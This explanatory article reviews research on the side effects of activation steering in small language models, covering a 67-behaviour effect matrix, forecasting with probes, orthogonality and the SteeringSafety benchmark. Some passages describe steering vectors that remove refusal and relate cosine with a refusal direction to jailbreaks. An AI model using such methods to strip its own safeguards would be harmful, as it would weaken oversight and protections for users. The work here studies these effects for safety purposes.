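The 67 behaviours come from general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, writing tests for code, showing empathy and detecting harmful intent. The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

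For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it to every token at one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it clearly moved its target behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector stayed in the study because steering other behaviours could still affect them.

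A behaviour can change only on prompts where it could appear. The study therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests.

For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They allowed perplexity to rise by at most 20% and checked for repetition. They then tried five evenly spaced strengths, from suppressing the behaviour to strengthening it, and generated four replies to each prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 replies per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

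### Working out one entry

The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. One entry, for example, is the effect of steering thoroughness on uncertainty disclosure (telling the user how sure the model is). The scores below are invented, and each is an average over four replies.

| Steering strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
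| Prompt A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Prompt B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Prompt C | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.07 |

For these strengths, the slope of the best-fitting straight line is the sum of each score times its strength, divided by 10. For prompt A, this is (−4 − 2.1 + 0 + 2.3 + 4.8) / 10 = 0.10.

The matrix entry is the average slope, 0.07. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 4, gives a total change of 0.28 points between the strongest suppression and the strongest amplification. A developer who starts from the unsteered model and steers in only one direction would therefore see about half that change.

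To test whether an entry could be due to chance, the researchers divided the average slope by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the slopes divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Here that gives 0.07 / (0.03 / √3), or about 4. With only three prompts, chance would produce a value this extreme about 6% of the time. With all 96 prompts, the same average and spread would give about 23, which chance would almost never produce.

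Each Gemma matrix has 3,432 entries to test. Even if steering had no side effects, a 5% threshold would flag about 170 of them. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the flagged entries should be false positives.

They also steered with random vectors at 7.5 times the normal strength, and scores changed by only about 0.007 points. This was a small test, but it suggests that the side effects depend on the vector's direction.

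### Common side effects with a shared pattern

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those effects (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Strongest tenth, at least (points) | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

On average, each vector changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The largest side effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative (offering help the user didn't ask for) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects varied widely. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

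Pairs of behaviours that seem bound to conflict, such as showing more initiative and giving more minimal answers, don't explain the high totals. Pairs that almost never occur together in ordinary text were no more common among the significant effects than among all the pairs tested.

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate, with more initiative, examples and background explanation, or briefer and punchier. In unsteered replies, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in scores, so overlapping definitions of the behaviours can't account for the result. The pattern also remained after the researchers corrected for length, so it can't be explained by the judge scoring long replies differently.

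A developer could catch many side effects by checking whether a vector makes replies more elaborate or briefer. The check would still miss many others, because about half of the significant effects were mostly unrelated to this pattern. These included much of the effect on safety behaviours in the Gemma models, but safety behaviours in Qwen followed the pattern more closely.

### Effects that differ by direction

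Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps thorough answers include more caveats, while answers that focus on uncertainty cover less of the subject. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Nearly all of these opposite-sign pairs passed a stricter test in the Gemma models, as did 46 of 53 in Qwen.

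The cosine between two vectors, a common check for side effects, can't predict such a pair. It is symmetric (the order of the two vectors doesn't change it), so it gives the same prediction for both of two opposite effects, as does any other symmetric measure.

An example with two coordinates, x and y, shows how opposite effects can arise. Suppose the thoroughness vector is (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to x − y and uncertainty disclosure in proportion to 0.5x + y.

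| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness: (1, 0) | +1 | +0.5 |
| Uncertainty: (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | +1.1 |

The uncertainty and thoroughness vectors each strengthen their own behaviour. The uncertainty vector also reduces thoroughness, even though the vectors' cosine similarity of 0.6 suggests that each should strengthen the other's behaviour. This happens because the effect depends on how later layers use the activation as well as on the angle between the vectors.

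In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best variant, which corrects for the tendency of all the vectors to point in broadly the same direction, reached 23%. But it helped only on the Gemma models, and a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

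Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. The best possible symmetric measure would get one sign wrong in each opposite pair, but would still get about 87 to 91% of the signs right among pairs linked both ways. Cosine does badly mainly because it doesn't account for the later layers.

Ong and colleagues also tested cosine with a refusal vector as a safety check, but it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the models. For one type of jailbreak, however, Li and colleagues found that cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variance in a vector's effect on safety in five of six models. They measured compliance with harmful requests, whereas the refusal scores in the 67-behaviour study are averages over six prompt sets, most of which contain little to refuse. Cosine may therefore be useful for judging a particular attack, but a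 low value doesn't show that a vector is safe in general.

### What orthogonal vectors guarantee

Behaviours steered along orthogonal vectors are not necessarily independent, though steering methods are often designed as if they were. In the example above, the vector (0, 1) is orthogonal to the thoroughness vector, yet adding it lowers thoroughness by 1. Orthogonality is a form of readout protection, so it protects only at the layer where the vectors are orthogonal. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for two tones of voice could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

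Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tested exact geometric independence. They steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise one of four values, such as social justice, when answering questions about climate change. Their correction moves the activation by the requested amount along the chosen value's vector without moving it along the other three. Judges compared steered and unsteered answers, so a score of 50% means no change.

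| | Steered answer emphasised the chosen value more | Steered answer emphasised other values more |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Pan and colleagues count this as an improvement because the gap between the columns grew from 5.9 to 14.0 points, making the steering more selective in relative terms. But the correction also reduced the emphasis on the other values, which had barely changed without it.

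Making vectors orthogonal can also weaken the steering. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), strict orthogonality between personality traits reduced their overlap but made steering substantially less effective.

The geometry of steering vectors can sometimes correctly predict how steering towards one trait affects another. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness were positively correlated, and steering towards nervousness increased carelessness 18% as much as it increased nervousness. But this is only one pair of traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B and found that the outcome also depended on how the model behaved without steering. Two traits that the model rarely showed by default could both weaken when steered together, but this never happened if it already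 showed one of them strongly.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method takes the later layers into account. It uses 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies per model, with no steering, and has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each behaviour, a set of weights r that estimates the judge's score from activations a few layers after the steered one.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer.
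3. For a steering vector v, compute r·(Wv). The sign forecasts whether the behaviour will increase or decrease, and the size helps to rank the effects.

In the earlier example, the thoroughness probe would be (1, −1). If W changes nothing, the forecast for the uncertainty vector is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If the layers in between halve the second coordinate, the vector becomes (0.6, 0.4) and the forecast is +0.2. Comparing the probe directly with the steering vector would then give the wrong sign.

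The table shows how well different methods ranked a vector's side effects without being given its measured effects. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect, and cover only behaviours with reliable probes. Because the measurements are noisy, even a second run of the experiment would score only about 0.83 to 0.91.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
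| Probes without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Copying requires a matrix that someone has already measured, so it can't replace the forecast on a new model. It also uses cosine to find the most similar vector, so cosine is fairly good at finding vectors with similar side effects, but poor at predicting how steering one behaviour affects another.

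The forecast got the direction right for 68%, 78% and 71% of the effects it ranked in the largest tenth, in the three models respectively. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity scored 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, so the forecast's lead over it could be due to chance. The forecast is more clearly better at ranking the effects overall, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

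When a flagged effect was among the largest tenth, the forecast predicted its direction correctly at least 90% of the time. But it flagged only 18 to 23% of those large effects, so a developer who tested only the flagged behaviours would miss most of the largest changes. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under steering found large effects more reliably, though this again requires a measured matrix.

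Most of the error comes from the probes. Replacing W's prediction with the activation change measured during actual steering clearly improved the ranking only in Gemma-3-12B. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.70. Probe weights that detect a behaviour in ordinary text apparently predict poorly how steering changes it. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that the directions that best detected a value were almost perpendicular to the ones that steered it.

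### How far the results extend

All three models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The study used one basic method, adding a fixed vector to every token, so the matrix doesn't show how many side effects a gate or projection would prevent. The prompts include no jailbreaks, so the matrix also can't show whether steered models would still refuse when given one.

The scores depend heavily on the judge model. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the replies that both scored. But when one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, the judge's correlation with those ratings met the study's standard of 0.70 on only four behaviours. The judge agreed very well with the researcher on empathy and harmful intent, but the lowest correlation for any behaviour was 0.30. Some entries may therefore describe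 what a judge model detects more than what a user would notice.

Using a single slope assumes that doubling the strength doubles the effect. A statistical test rejected this assumption in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was usually slight. The assumption is less reliable beyond the tested range, where text starts to break down. Averaging over six prompt sets can hide an effect that appears in only one of them, or that has opposite signs in two.

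### SteeringSafety: fewer steered behaviours, more established tests

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured side effects with 18 existing datasets instead of a single judge. They used five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to remove refusal, reduce two kinds of hallucination or reduce two kinds of social bias, then tested all the other behaviours.

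They measure efficacy as the gain divided by the room for improvement, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 50%. For side effects, they square the changes on the other datasets, average the squares and take the square root. This gives large side effects more weight than a plain average would. For example, changes of 0, 0 and 12 points give 6.9 instead of 4. The table shows this side-effect measure in percentage points, averaged over models and methods.

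| Measured behaviour | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning hardly changed, but other behaviours changed much more in some cases than on average. Social behaviour worsened by up to 76%, and steering against hallucination shifted political answers by as much as 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Of the 990 side effects, 343 were improvements, but the harmful ones were larger and accounted for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

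Many of these tests have known correct answers, so their results depend less on a judge than those of the 67-behaviour matrix do. The social scores, however, come from GPT-4o, whose agreement with human raters is good but not close. The replies were at most 64 tokens long, too short to reveal problems that develop over a longer answer.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination was more effective, but side effects often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with CAST's gate kept steering against refusal more effective and brought side effects back near their level with the filter. The gate worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set it up, and it often triggered when it shouldn't have.
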